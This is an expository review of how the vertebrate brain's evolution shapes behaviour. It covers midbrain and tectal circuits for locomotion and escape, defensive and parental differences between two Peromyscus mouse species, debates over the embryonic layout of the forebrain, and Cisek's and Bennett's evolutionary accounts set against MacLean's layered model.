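A region of the midbrain triggers walking and controls its speed. In 1966 Mark Shik, Fyodor Severin and Grigori Orlovsky cut through the brainstems of cats to disconnect the forebrain, and placed the animals on a treadmill. When they stimulated a small area at the back of the midbrain, the cats walked. Increasing the current made them trot and then gallop, although the current did not supply the stepping rhythm. The area, now known as the mesencephalic locomotor region, acts through hindbrain neurons to activate the spinal cord circuits that produce this rhythm.

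Later researchers found a corresponding region in lampreys and salamanders. Stimulating it more strongly makes a lamprey swim faster and makes a salamander switch from stepping to swimming. The command is similar in all these animals, but the resulting movement depends on the animal's body and spinal cord.

### Approach and escape in the optic tectum

The optic tectum helps an animal decide whether to approach something or flee from it. Cisek describes a separate pathway for each response. Each eye sends its signals mainly to the tectum on the opposite side. The escape pathway runs from each half of the tectum down the same side of the brainstem. If a shadow looms on a fish's left, the left eye excites the right tectum, which activates muscles on the right, and the body bends away from the shadow. The approach pathway starts in the front part of the tectum, which responds to objects ahead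 of the animal, and crosses to the other side of the brainstem, so the animal turns towards the object.

A threshold often determines whether an animal approaches or escapes. Small, weak stimuli that resemble prey activate the approach pathway. A large, fast-growing shape activates the escape pathway, which has a higher threshold and inhibits approach when active.

The two pathways also choose a direction differently. An animal that chases the average position of two prey will miss both, so neurons in the approach system inhibit one another until the system selects one target. Averaging makes more sense in escape, where the animal must find a clear route past several obstacles or threats at once. Cisek cites evidence for these circuits in lampreys, jawed fish, amphibians, birds and mammals, and places the escape pathway earlier in evolution than the approach pathway.

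In mammals, the tectum (the superior colliculus) still contributes to escape. Mice freeze or run for shelter when a dark disc expands above them, much as they would if a bird of prey approached. *The neural circuits of innate fear* reports that they can respond within 250 milliseconds, which leaves little time for processing elsewhere in the brain. Stimulating the superior colliculus electrically or chemically produces defensive behaviour, and damaging it impairs the response to an approaching threat.

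Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, traced freezing and fleeing to two groups of neurons in the superior colliculus with separate pathways. According to *Corticostriatal control of defense behavior in mice induced by auditory looming cues*, one route to freezing passes through the thalamus, while a route to flight goes to the periaqueductal grey, a column of cells around the fluid-filled channel of the midbrain. The tectum's role in defence is very old, but in mammals the tectum works partly through the forebrain.

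### Two mice with different instincts

The deer mouse *Peromyscus maniculatus* and the oldfield mouse *P. polionotus* diverged only about 2 million years ago and can still interbreed. Their behavior differs enough to show how quickly evolution can alter the hypothalamus and brainstem.

In *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025) showed deer mice and oldfield mice the same looming shape. The deer mice, which live in dense vegetation, mostly ran, while the oldfield mice, which live in open country, briefly froze. Running makes sense when cover is nearby, and keeping still may help an animal in the open avoid notice.

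The researchers then used light to switch on neurons in the upper part of the periaqueductal grey. Deer mice sped up, but oldfield mice did not. When the researchers silenced these neurons in deer mice during a looming stimulus, the animals ran later, at about the same time as oldfield mice. Baier and colleagues conclude that the two species have different thresholds for escape, and that the difference arises in the brain and not in the sense organs. The two experiments together make a good case for this, but they don't identify which genes changed, or whether the change lies in these neurons or in their connections.

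In *Ambient Light Impacts Innate Behaviors of New-World and Old-World Mice*, researchers exposed 39 deer mice, 41 oldfield mice and 26 house mice to four kinds of overhead threat, including a looming disc and a small disc that swept past. All three species used a similar set of defensive behaviours. Hopi Hoekstra, who led the *Nature* study with Karl Farrow, says in VIB's *Scientists discover brain switch that controls freeze-or-flight survival instincts* that natural selection often adjusts existing circuits instead of building new pathways.

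Oldfield mice are monogamous, and fathers look after their young almost as much as mothers do, whereas deer mice are promiscuous, and fathers provide little or no care in the laboratory. *Post-mating parental behavior trajectories differ across four species of deer mice* estimates that both parents give substantial care, as in oldfield mice, in only about 5 percent of mammal species. Monogamy has nevertheless evolved at least twice in the genus *Peromyscus*, according to *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation*.

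Chen and colleagues found four groups of neurons whose numbers differed between the two species. They also stained brain sections for vasopressin and oxytocin and counted the cells in the paraventricular and supraoptic nuclei of the hypothalamus.

| Type of neuron | Species with more | Ratio from gene activity | Ratio from stained cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressin | Deer mouse | 1.6 | 1.5 and 2.1 |
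| Oxytocin | Deer mouse | 1.6 | 3.1 and 4.7 |
| Galanin, with the marker *Th* | Oldfield mouse | 1.6 | No count |
| *Tac1* and *Prok2* | Oldfield mouse | 3.4 | No count |

The cell counts matter because the initial search used a loose statistical threshold, at which up to about 30 percent of the differences could be false positives. The staining confirmed the results for vasopressin and oxytocin. The result for galanin neurons already had stronger statistical support, and it fits findings in house mice, where activating galanin neurons in the preoptic area makes fathers groom pups. But a comparison of two species can't show that having more of these neurons made oldfield mice better parents.

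The evidence for vasopressin is stronger because it includes genetics. *Behavioral genetics and genomics* describes how researchers crossed the two species, followed the inheritance of parental behaviour and combined this with measurements of gene activity in the hypothalamus, which led them to the vasopressin gene. This gene is nearly three times as active in the hypothalamus of the deer mouse, the less parental species, and Chen and colleagues link the difference to how much the parents work on the nest. The extra vasopressin neurons may explain part of the difference in gene activity.

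Not every behavioral difference between wild populations is innate. Island and mainland deer mice differ in aggression, but their offspring did not when raised in the same laboratory. The differences in parental care persist in the laboratory and pass to the offspring of crosses, so they must be at least partly genetic.

Two species can therefore have the same brain regions, and even the same cell types, but different instincts. Evolution can change the number of cells, the activity of a gene or the threshold of a circuit. Researchers have so far seen some brainstem nuclei only in humans, which suggests that evolution may also add cell groups over longer periods.

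### What adult animals can do without a cortex

If the hypothalamus and brainstem organise much of behaviour, an animal should still be able to do many things without its cortex. MacLean's hamsters lost their cortex as newborns, so removing it in adults is a stricter test.

In the late nineteenth century, the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz removed most of the cerebral hemispheres from adult dogs in several operations. One dog lived for 18 months. It walked, slept and woke, and it growled and snapped when someone handled it. It ate food that touched its muzzle but did not search for food, and it no longer recognised people. Goltz's operations also damaged tissue beneath the cortex, so the loss of cortex may not explain all of these deficits.

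Later, more precise surgery showed that adult rats without a neocortex can walk, climb, swim and groom. After some help with feeding, they can eat and drink enough to maintain their weight, though they use their paws and tongues clumsily and build nests poorly.

Cutting the brain lower down has more severe effects. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren separated the brainstem of rats from the whole forebrain, including the hypothalamus. When the experimenters put liquids into the rats' mouths, the rats still swallowed sugar solution and rejected bitter liquids. But they did not seek food, and they would have starved without tube feeding. A rat can thus accept or reject a taste without its forebrain, but it needs some of the forebrain to seek food.

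The coordinated display of rage in cats depends on the rear part of the hypothalamus. In 1928 the physiologist Philip Bard removed the cortex and much of the remaining forebrain from cats. Afterwards a light touch was enough to make them hiss, arch their backs and lash out. This "sham rage" disappeared when he also removed the rear part of the hypothalamus.

In 1948 Bard and Vernon Mountcastle removed only the neocortex from cats, and the cats became unusually placid. This is evidence against MacLean's fourth claim, insofar as it makes the neocortex the main restraint on rage. The cats became ferocious after a further operation on older parts of the forebrain, including the amygdala. But other laboratories found that damage to the amygdala made cats tamer, so it remains unclear which structure provides the restraint.

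When a behaviour survives an operation, the remaining tissue can produce it, at least after some recovery. But an intact animal may produce the same behaviour differently. For example, although mice can defend themselves through the superior colliculus, the study of looming sounds found that their defence against such sounds depends on a pathway from the cortex to the striatum.

Losing a behaviour after brain tissue is removed does not prove that the tissue produced it. In 1966 James Sprague removed the visual areas of the cortex on one side of a cat's brain, and the cat stopped responding to objects on the opposite side. He then removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side, and the cat responded to them again. The remaining colliculus had been able to guide the response, but the first operation had left it suppressed by signals from the other side.

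Results from rats and cats don't transfer directly to humans. A rat walks soon after losing its motor cortex, whereas a person with extensive damage to the same area may never walk normally again. Humans have the same midbrain and spinal circuits for walking, but in humans the circuits depend much more on the cortex.

### The dispute over the embryonic layout

Anatomists agree that all vertebrates have a hypothalamus but disagree about where it belongs in the plan of the brain. Its place is hard to determine because the neural tube bends sharply as it grows and some parts grow much faster than others, so a structure that lies below another in the adult may have started out in front of it.

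The columnar model, which C. Judson Herrick proposed in 1910, divides the middle of the forebrain into lengthwise columns stacked one above another. The thalamus is near the top, the prethalamus is below it, and the hypothalamus is at the bottom. In this model, all three belong to the diencephalon, and the telencephalon lies in front of them.

The prosomere model, which Luis Puelles and John Rubenstein introduced in 1993, divides the forebrain crosswise instead, into segments like those of the hindbrain. Each segment, or prosomere, runs from the roof of the neural tube to its floor. In this model, the brain's long axis follows the bend and ends in the hypothalamus. The hypothalamus and telencephalon together form the two front segments, and the next three contain the prethalamus, thalamus and pretectum. The current version also counts the midbrain as part of the forebrain and divides the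 midbrain into two more segments.

Puelles supports this with the order in which neurons mature. The lower half of the tube's wall produces neurons before the upper half. In a chick embryo almost three days old, a stain for an enzyme in young neurons shows a sharp border between the halves that bends along with the brain. Relative to this border, the thalamus and prethalamus lie one behind the other, as segments would, rather than one above the other, which is a strong objection to the columnar model. Puelles also explains why the brain bends. The upper half keeps growing for longer, and because the halves are joined, the tube has to curve.

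Manning, Chinnaiya and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving forebrain developmental organisation by analysis of differential growth patterns*, tested the prosomere model by following cells as the brain grew. They injected dye into twelve zones of the neural tube in chick embryos after about a day and a half of incubation, and usually checked two days later where the dyed cells had gone. They combined more than 300 dye patterns with earlier maps of the upper part of the tube to build a three-dimensional model of the growing forebrain.

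When the researchers drew the supposed segment boundaries on the young embryo and let the model grow, the boundaries did not end up where the prosomere model places them. Much of the lower hypothalamus started out behind the future telencephalon, beneath the tissue that forms the prethalamus and thalamus, and then moved forward. Only the front part of the lower hypothalamus started out beneath the telencephalon.

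The researchers also looked for the boundary that should divide the hypothalamus between the two front segments. In mouse embryos, two proposed marker genes were more active towards the rear, as predicted. The activity of others faded gradually or appeared on both sides, and some differences seemed to reflect how mature the cells were. In chick embryos, two boundaries that should have crossed at right angles ran along the same line. Prosomere maps relied heavily on mouse embryos at later stages, when growth has already distorted the hypothalamus.

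Two further experiments tested which regions are closely related. When a drug blocked the signal for forming the lower part of the neural tube, some hypothalamic cells at the front switched on a gene typical of the telencephalon, and some further back switched on genes typical of the prethalamus. The researchers also mixed cells from different regions in a dish, where related cells tend to mingle and unrelated ones tend to separate. Cells from the paraventricular hypothalamus, the upper part of the hypothalamus, mingled with cells from the prethalamus but not with those from the telencephalon.

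Manning and colleagues propose a "tripartite hypothalamus" that lies beneath the telencephalon, the prethalamus with the paraventricular hypothalamus, and a narrow signalling zone between the prethalamus and thalamus.

| | Columnar model | Prosomere model | Tripartite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the hypothalamus | Diencephalon | With the telencephalon, in the two front segments | Mostly diencephalon, with its front part beneath the telencephalon |
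| Division of the forebrain | Lengthwise columns | Crosswise segments | One crosswise boundary region, with no segments in front of it |
| Front end of the long axis | Telencephalon | Hypothalamus | Hypothalamus, at no fixed point |

The new model partly returns to columns but keeps the bent border from the prosomere model. The evidence against a segment boundary inside the hypothalamus is strong because it comes from cell tracking, gene mapping and cell mixing. The evidence for the new layout is weaker, because the dye experiments used only chicks and the mouse data are compatible with the layout but can't establish it. Cells from the prethalamus also survived poorly when mixed with cells from the telencephalon, so that comparison is missing. These findings don't challenge the division of the hindbrain into segments.

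A fish's hypothalamus is homologous to a human's under either model. The dispute matters more for comparing smaller parts, because Puelles identifies homologous parts by their place in the embryonic plan. It also affects where the hypothalamus ends, though both sides now include the subthalamic nucleus, which neuroscientists usually treat as part of the basal ganglia circuit.

### Separate progenitors for the front and back of the brain

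Another study, *Two parallel lineage-committed progenitors contribute to the developing brain*, casts doubt on the older division into forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain. Dundes, Jokhai and colleagues (2025) asked whether one kind of early cell produces the whole brain. They studied mouse embryos about seven and a half days old, before the neural tube forms. The tissue that will become the brain already contained two populations of cells, one with the gene *Otx2* active and the other with *Gbx2* active.

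The researchers permanently marked the *Gbx2* cells during a window of about 12 hours. Just before birth, the descendants of these cells were in the hindbrain and almost entirely absent from the forebrain and midbrain. In a second experiment, they marked scattered cells regardless of which of the two genes was active. Of 494 clusters of descendants, about 63 percent were in the forebrain or midbrain, 33 percent were in the hindbrain, and very few spanned both regions.

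These results show only what the cells normally become. To test whether they could become something else, the team grew both populations from human stem cells and exposed each to the signals that normally produce the other's part of the brain. Cells of the front type did not form hindbrain, and cells of the rear type largely failed to form forebrain or midbrain. The two types also packaged their DNA differently, leaving different genes accessible. Dundes and colleagues acknowledge that other treatments might convert one type into the other, and that cells in a dish don't reproduce all the conditions in an embryo.

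*Nature Neuroscience* published the study in September 2026. Cockerill (2026), in *Textbook Rewrite*, reports that the researchers found the two populations in embryos of mice, macaques, chickens, zebrafish and acorn worms, whose common ancestor lived about 550 million years ago. Acorn worms have no brain like a vertebrate's, so the division into front and rear populations may be older than the vertebrate brain.

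Research on amphioxus also points to an early division of the brain in two. The Centre for Genomic Regulation's *New study revises the development and evolutionary origin of the vertebrate brain* (2017) describes a map, which Puelles helped to produce, of gene activity in the animal's neural tube. The map has a front and a rear region but no separate midbrain. A single territory in the front region corresponds to the thalamus, pretectum and midbrain of vertebrates. When experimenters disable the signalling centres that normally separate these three parts in vertebrates, the parts also remain a single territory. Amphioxus may have lost some divisions that its ancestors had, but the vertebrate experiments make it more plausible that the three parts share an origin.

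On this evidence, the hypothalamus and midbrain come from the same early cell population as the cortex, and the hindbrain comes from another. The brainstem includes both the midbrain and the hindbrain, so it has two sources and does not form a unit with the hypothalamus in the embryo.

Kyle Loh, who led the Stanford study, told Live Science's *Is the brain actually 2 nervous systems smooshed together?* that the front and back of the brain come from different sources and are pushed together so that they look like one organ. This fits the data on embryos. Loh has also suggested that evolution brought together two existing nervous systems, an idea similar to one in Cisek's account of early animals. But the separate cell populations in an embryo could also have arisen when a single ancestral system divided, and Cockerill notes that it isn't yet clear from the evidence whether the two parts evolved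 independently.

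## Explaining behaviour by the order in which circuits evolved

MacLean tried to explain human behaviour by the order in which parts of the brain evolved. His order was wrong, but a better one could still be useful. Paul Cisek, a neuroscientist at the University of Montréal, described a way to use such an order in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (2019). This method, phylogenetic refinement, starts with the simplest control circuit an early animal could have had. Every later mechanism must be a modification of an earlier one, and comparisons between species should support each change wherever possible. Cisek then uses the circuits to work out which functions a theory of behaviour has to explain.

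### The trouble with mental categories

Most neuroscientists work in the opposite direction. They take a function such as perception, attention or decision-making and look for the part of the brain that performs it. Cisek objects that these categories are much older than neuroscience. Plato and Descartes believed in a nonphysical mind, which needed perception to learn about the world and action to affect it. Psychologists later replaced this mind with cognition, which they also placed between perception and action.

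Researchers have long argued, for example, over whether neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, near the top and back of the brain, represent the objects an animal attends to or the movements it intends to make. Cisek thinks this dilemma arises from the categories researchers use. If the region helps an animal select among possible actions, its activity should reflect both the objects and the movements.

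Pessoa and colleagues call the standard mental terms "epistemically sterile", partly because the definitions are circular. Neuroscientists class the amygdala as part of the emotional brain because of its role in fear, then define emotional processing as what the amygdala and the regions that work with it do.

Evolutionary history might supply better categories because it limits what a brain can be like. Mutations change how an embryo develops, and a change to an early stage usually disrupts the later ones. New circuits are therefore mostly altered versions of old ones. Cisek and Hayden (2022), in *Neuroscience needs evolution*, give the example of the vertebrate retina, whose structure nobody could have predicted from the purpose of an eye. Its light-sensitive cells lie behind several layers of other cells and face away from the light. In the ancestors of vertebrates, these cells pointed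 outward from a flat sheet of tissue, which then folded into a tube with the cells pointing inward. This did no harm in a small, transparent animal. By the time vertebrates had sharp eyesight, turning the cells round would have wrecked the development of the rest of the visual system.

The old categories may still be useful. In *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, Krickel and Goddu compare replacing them with revising them. Researchers who start afresh have to show that their new categories describe cognition at all, while those who revise the existing ones may inherit their faults. Krickel and Goddu prefer revision, in which scientists merge two capacities that turn out to be homologous and split a capacity that turns out to be two. *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (2022) also predicts that neuroscientists will revise their categories by repeated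 adjustment. Cisek's practice is less radical than his rhetoric, since he wants to keep the data from experiments on attention and memory and reinterpret them.

### A controller for hunger

Cisek's first controller keeps an animal's nutrients within a tolerable range. When they run low, the animal moves at random. Food is unevenly distributed, so moving tends to bring a hungry animal to a richer place, where it feeds and the hunger subsides. Cisek calls a condition an "impetus" if it prompts an action that tends to remove it. Hunger is an impetus for feeding, and a nearby predator is an impetus for escape.

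Engineers call this arrangement negative feedback. More hunger leads to more feeding (a positive effect), and more feeding leads to less hunger (a negative one). Multiplying the two signs gives a negative, so the loop corrects itself. In Cisek's account, every circuit that evolved later also belongs to a loop of this kind, though the loops extend further and further into the animal's surroundings.

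A hungry animal that can detect food should stay and eat if food is present, which Cisek calls exploitation, and travel if there is none, which he calls exploration. He suggests that animals could do both more than 750 million years ago, before they had brains. In this scenario, which he describes as hypothetical, one network of cells sensed chemicals and released hormones, and another produced contractions that either drew in water to filter or pushed the animal along. The best support for it is that in nematodes, flatworms, molluscs and vertebrates, dopamine promotes searching close to where food was recently found. This makes an ancient link between dopamine and foraging likely, but it provides little evidence about the anatomy of the first animals with neurons.

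Feedback models alone can't establish the evolutionary history of behaviour. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* points out that these models also fit the flexible behaviour of organisms without neurons, and that tracing the evolutionary links between such behaviours is a task for comparative genetics. A feedback loop can describe behaviour, but the evidence for each evolutionary step has to come from comparing species.

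### Feeding or fleeing, from chordates to primates

The choice between feeding and fleeing recurs throughout the sequence. In early chordates, which probably resembled amphioxus, a forerunner of the hypothalamus controlled filter feeding. A forerunner of the tectum triggered fast swimming when a shadow fell on a patch of light-sensitive cells. In Cisek's 2022 model, escape inhibits all foraging activity. The escape circuit responded only to a drop in light, so a harmless shadow could interrupt feeding as easily as a predator's shadow could.

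The tectum of early vertebrates had separate pathways for approach and escape, so a hungry fish could hunt and still flee from a predator. Cisek's evidence is strongest for this stage, because the pathways are widespread among living vertebrates.

The telencephalon made the choice between approach and escape depend on experience. Cisek believes that it began as an outgrowth of the hypothalamus for assessing food by smell before eating it. He divides the early pallium into two parts. The ventrolateral part served local foraging. It combined smell, touch and sight, and used bursts of dopamine to learn which combinations meant food or danger. It then acted through the basal ganglia to release either the approach or the escape pathway, while the tectum continued to aim the movement. This allowed a fish to learn to leave its food at the first sign of a familiar predator.

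The medial part, which later became the hippocampus, used odours and landmarks to guide longer journeys to better feeding grounds. Experiments on toads fit this division, since their medial pallium is more active when they find water by the layout of their surroundings than when they follow a specific cue.

The claim that the telencephalon began with smell is less certain. *From the spinal cord networks to evolutionary insights on the vertebrate forebrain* notes that anatomists used to think the lamprey pallium dealt only with smell, and reports that it also has a motor area, a visual area and a map of the body surface. Cisek accepts that these areas probably go back to the common ancestor of lampreys and mammals. If so, any stage at which the pallium served only smell must be older than that ancestor, and no living vertebrate preserves it.

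On land, animals could see much further and had more places to go. Cisek proposes that the dorsal pallium became specialised for detecting affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions an environment makes possible. For example, a lizard that has spotted a hawk needs somewhere to hide. As it runs towards an overhanging rock, the bright texture above the edge expands quickly across its retina, while the dark texture below expands more slowly. If the edge lies just above the point the lizard is heading for, there is a gap of about the right height. Neurons could detect this pattern without forming a detailed image, because the tectum already has a map for steering.

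Recordings from turtles show that this is possible. Neurons in their dorsal cortex respond to areas of the visual field too large to give a sharp picture, but they are sensitive to motion and to borders between light and dark. The region also receives signals from the locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus involved in arousal. Cisek predicts that cells which detect shelter should respond differently after a loud noise or a looming shape. In 2022 he knew of no experiment that had tested this, and he called the idea speculative. He also suggests that the neighbouring lateral pallium kept an animal alert after a predator left, which would have affected how soon it resumed feeding.

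Early mammals were small and nocturnal, and relied more on smell, hearing and touch than on sight. Their tectum shrank and their dorsal pallium became the neocortex. Cisek divides foraging into searching for food, handling it and eating it, and assigns each to its own region of the neocortex. He places another region, for defensive actions such as freezing, near the auditory cortex. The basal ganglia now also sent signals back to the cortex through the thalamus, so they could select among these regions as they had long selected among circuits in the midbrain. Once a region was active, neurons within it competed to determine the exact movement. A mammal digging insects out of a rotten log would use its handling region until a sudden noise switched control to the defensive region.

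In primates, the regions for handling expanded into separate systems for reaching, grasping, climbing, looking and defending the body. Researchers have produced such actions by stimulating the cortex of macaques, squirrel monkeys, galagos, tree shrews and rodents. Macaques and galagos have similar maps of these actions in the cortex, which suggests that the arrangement dates from the first primates, about 70 million years ago. Monkeys also have a fovea, a spot of sharp vision on the retina. Before they move, and before any predator appears, they can judge from a distance whether a fruit is worth a dangerous trip along the branches.

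A recent anatomical study supports the idea of parallel channels. In *Projection-defined modules reveal mouse motor cortex architecture*, Falasconi, Kanodia and colleagues (2026) sorted the mouse motor cortex by where its fibres go below the cortex. They found 16 modules, which also differ in their cell types and in their connections with the rest of the cortex. The motor cortex is thus organised in relation to the older structures it acts on. Behavioural experiments are needed to test whether each module serves one kind of natural behaviour, as Cisek's theory would suggest.

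By the end of the sequence, several parts of an animal's brain can decide between actions such as feeding and fleeing. Cisek distinguishes decisions in the hypothalamus (whether to feed or rest), the tectum (whether to approach or avoid), the basal ganglia (which type of behaviour to engage in) and the neocortex (which movement to make). He concludes that the brain has many selection mechanisms but no single system for decision-making.

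Cisek explains the origin of knowledge in a similar way. The medial pallium may at first have learned routes only while an animal was hungry and searching for food. If the learning later continued in well-fed animals, they would have built up a map of their surroundings for future use. He thinks abstract thought probably developed through more steps of this kind, but he leaves open whether humans have a separate cognitive system.

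### Circuits without a fixed hierarchy

Pessoa and colleagues also start from behaviour, but they doubt that the brain has a stable chain of command. They describe an animal that notices a cheetah and keeps grazing. The animal is hungry and has a clear escape route, and the cheetah is alone and not approaching. In the animal's experience, cheetahs are dangerous only when they attack from hiding. If any of these conditions changes, the animal may move away slowly or run.

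Ethologists often divide defensive behaviour into three phases, according to whether a predator is absent, present or about to strike. Pessoa and colleagues reject the idea that each phase has a separate neural system. They suggest looking first at the superior colliculus and the periaqueductal grey, which can connect with different parts of the forebrain as the situation develops. So the same behaviour may depend on different circuits at different times, and one circuit may contribute to several behaviours.

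Their main evidence is the wiring of the forebrain. The basolateral amygdala connects with all four sectors of the pallium. The central amygdala is part of a loop that, like those of the basal ganglia, runs through the thalamus and back to the cortex. In the paraventricular nucleus, a thalamic nucleus on this route, single neurons branch to both the striatum and the central amygdala. Signals about food, danger and the state of the body therefore have many opportunities to mix.

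This is a good argument against a sealed-off emotional brain, but a weaker one against every mental category. A region can have connections almost everywhere and still make a specialised contribution, and anatomy alone doesn't show how much a given pathway matters when an animal decides to flee. Pessoa and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know relatively little about the circuits for assessing threats in mammals. Cisek also places the hypothalamus at the top of a hierarchy, whereas Pessoa and colleagues think the brain has no fixed hierarchy.

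### How the cortex uses older motor centres

In *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026), the neuroscientists Murray Sherman and Martin Usrey argue that the cortex controls behaviour indirectly, through layer 5 neurons whose fibres run to older motor centres. *Neocortical layer 5 subclasses* describes two kinds of neuron in this layer. One projects to other areas of cortex and to the striatum, and the other to targets such as the superior colliculus and the pons. According to UC Davis' *Evolutionary Thinking*, which summarises an earlier article by Sherman and Usrey, circuits for complex movement already existed when the cortex evolved, so the cortex used them instead of duplicating them.

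Sherman and Usrey apply this to efference copies and attention. An efference copy is a duplicate of a motor command that helps an animal distinguish the effects of its own movements from events in the world. If the fibre carrying the command branches, one branch can reach a motor centre while another delivers the copy elsewhere, so the brain needs no special copying device. They explain attention as competition among signals that many parts of the cortex send to the same few motor centres, where only some signals can prevail. Textbooks usually attribute the limits of attention to the limited capacity of the cortex instead.

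The account of efference copies follows naturally from the anatomy. The account of attention is probably incomplete, since Cisek cites evidence that stimuli also compete within the visual areas of the cortex. The cortex is still necessary even though it works through older centres, since damage to the motor cortex has lasting effects on human walking. Cisek adds that mammals developed more direct pathways from the cortex to the spinal cord, which allow finer control, though researchers disagree about how new these pathways are.

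### Bennett's five breakthroughs

Bennett also builds on Cisek's method but organises the history around abilities. He argues that many changes in the brain at each stage served one new capability, which animals then used for many purposes. He compares the brain to a house that has just acquired electricity. The wires and switches make little sense one at a time, and the lamps, heaters and telephones seem unrelated until one knows that they all use the same power.

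| Breakthrough | Ancestors | New capability | Main changes in the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Early bilaterians (animals with a left and a right side) | Turning towards good things and away from bad ones | A first brain, and chemical signals that outlast a stimulus |
| Reinforcing | Early vertebrates | Learning from reward which actions pay off | Pallium, basal ganglia, tectum, cerebellum |
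| Simulating | Early mammals | Trying out actions in the imagination | Neocortex |
| Mentalizing | Early primates | Modelling one's own mind and those of others | New prefrontal and multisensory areas |
| Speaking | Early humans | Language and music | New connections of the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres |

Each breakthrough depends on the one before. A steering animal classifies food as good and heat as bad by inborn rules, and combines the two signals to decide whether to advance or turn. Hunger strengthens the food signal. In early vertebrates, the same inborn classifications control dopamine. The basal ganglia learn to predict the dopamine and subtract this prediction, leaving a prediction error, which signals that things went better or worse than expected. An animal can then learn a series of steps towards food, including when to take each one.

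Simulation uses this learning system without any movement. In Bennett's model, a mammal that reaches a fork in its path pauses because predictions in its anterior cingulate cortex conflict. The cingulate cortex then prompts the hippocampus to run through one route, and the sensory cortex produces the sights and sounds that would go with it. The basal ganglia respond to the imagined route as they would to a real one. If imagining the route leads to enough dopamine, the animal sets off along it.

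Mentalizing also uses a model, in this case of the simulating system itself. Bennett argues that the mammalian system can plan only for present needs, while the primate system can predict what the animal will want later. His example is a person who buys food for the week without being hungry.

Bennett offers this model as a useful approximation, not a full theory. Its main weakness is the inference from a new structure to a new ability. Ravens plan for the future without a neocortex, so simulation doesn't require one. Bennett can reply that birds evolved simulation separately, since he never claims that only mammals have it. But his date for simulation then depends on the common ancestor of birds and mammals having lacked it, which planning in ravens can't confirm or rule out.

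### Testing the proposed sequences

Nobody can observe how an extinct animal behaved. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, which lists 13 hypotheses, describes identifying our ancestors' abilities as a challenge for the whole approach. The anatomy of extinct animals can also be uncertain. According to *Evolution of mammalian sensorimotor cortex*, it is unclear whether the first mammals had a primary motor cortex. A separate motor area is typical of placental mammals, but they are only one of the three surviving branches of mammals, and few monotremes, which form another branch, are left to compare.

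Behaviour is also hard to compare because two species can do the same thing in different ways. *Cognitive phylogenies, the Darwinian logic of descent* warns against a "functionalist fallacy", in which researchers record which species pass a test and ignore the processes involved. Bennett's model is more vulnerable to this error than Cisek's because it dates abilities. But Cisek also has to assign functions to circuits, and a homologous part can change its function, as the forelimbs of bats did. The dorsal pallium of the first amniotes may likewise have had a function that neither turtles nor mammals have preserved.

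Cisek and Hayden acknowledge the difficulty. They add that a species may fail a test because the task is unnatural for it, and they favour comparing the computations behind a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Cisek also argues that comparisons can reveal how a lineage changed, even if nobody can know exactly why. This is a fair defence of his account of the tectum, where related circuits have similar functions in many lineages. It is a weaker defence of his account of the dorsal pallium, which depends largely on the proposed function.

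More than one evolutionary explanation can fit the same anatomy. Cisek and Bennett both derive the neocortex from the dorsal pallium of early amniotes, but Cisek thinks its expansion gave mammals more kinds of action to select from, while Bennett thinks it let them imagine actions in advance. Cisek links the prefrontal cortex of primates with foraging in trees, and Bennett links it with understanding minds. Both accounts could be partly right, and knowing the order of the anatomical changes isn't enough to choose between them. That would take experiments such as the one Cisek proposes on shelter-detecting cells.

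The choice of behaviour also matters, because a history that began with mating might divide the pallium differently. Cisek concentrates on finding food and avoiding predators, and expects the same principles to apply to finding mates. In a commentary on his 2019 article, the Psychonomic Society asked for an account of flocking, mating and parenting. This is a large gap because the hypothalamus, which he places at the top, also controls reproduction and parental care.

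A sequence that ends with humans can also lead readers back to the ladder view. Cisek's evolutionary tree has humans at one end, but he explains that he drew it this way to make room for labels, and that a similar tree could lead to any species. Bennett calls his account deliberately human-centred. Readers may miss these warnings. *One Earth + One Health*, an article on global challenges, presents Bennett's breakthroughs under the heading of phylogenetic refinement and describes them as "cumulative additions to adaptive behavior".

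The history itself counters the idea of steady progress better than a warning would. Early mammals lost some of their colour vision and part of their tectum, which is hard to describe as an improvement. A refinement account of the crow would match the human one up to the first amniotes. It would then follow animals that stayed active by day and kept a large tectum. In these animals, the dorsal ventricular ridge became the main region for recognising food and danger. Cisek sketches the beginning of this branch but leaves the rest to others.

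### How refinement differs from layering

MacLean and Cisek disagree about almost everything, but both think the brain's evolutionary history explains its organisation, and both describe several systems that compete for control of behaviour.

| | MacLean's layering | Cisek's refinement |
|---|---|---|
| What evolution does | Adds a new brain to the old ones | Divides and extends existing circuits |
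| What happens to older parts | They stay much the same | They change along with the rest |
| How the systems relate | As semi-independent brains | As parallel loops through shared structures |
| How functions divide | Into instinct, emotion and reason | By type of interaction, such as escaping or reaching |
| What is at the top | Neocortex | Hypothalamus |
| How conflicts end | The newest layer restrains the others | Actions compete at several levels |

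Cisek and Hayden accept that refinement can involve additions, such as a new stage at the end of development or a duplicated system whose copies then specialise. Scientists disagree about how much of the human cortex is new. *Brain changes with evolution*, from How Emotions Are Made, reports that Barbara Finlay sees no new regions since the first mammals, while Todd Preuss argues that rodents lack a lateral prefrontal cortex. Cisek's method could accommodate either answer, provided any new region arose from an existing one and became part of its circuits. Work on salamanders supports this picture at the level of cells. According to Columbia University's *Not So Different, You and I* (2026), Maria Tosches's laboratory found that the mammalian cortex evolved through changes in the genetic programmes of ancient cell types, rather than from entirely new types.

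Some of Cisek's allies stay closer to MacLean. Sherman and Usrey describe a layered hierarchy in which evolution elaborated old circuits and added new ones. Bennett writes that the mentalizing network is "literally built on top of" older structures, and in his account the basal ganglia keep doing their old job without distinguishing real experience from imagined. But unlike MacLean, they don't give the older parts minds of their own, and in both accounts the newer parts can act only through the older ones.

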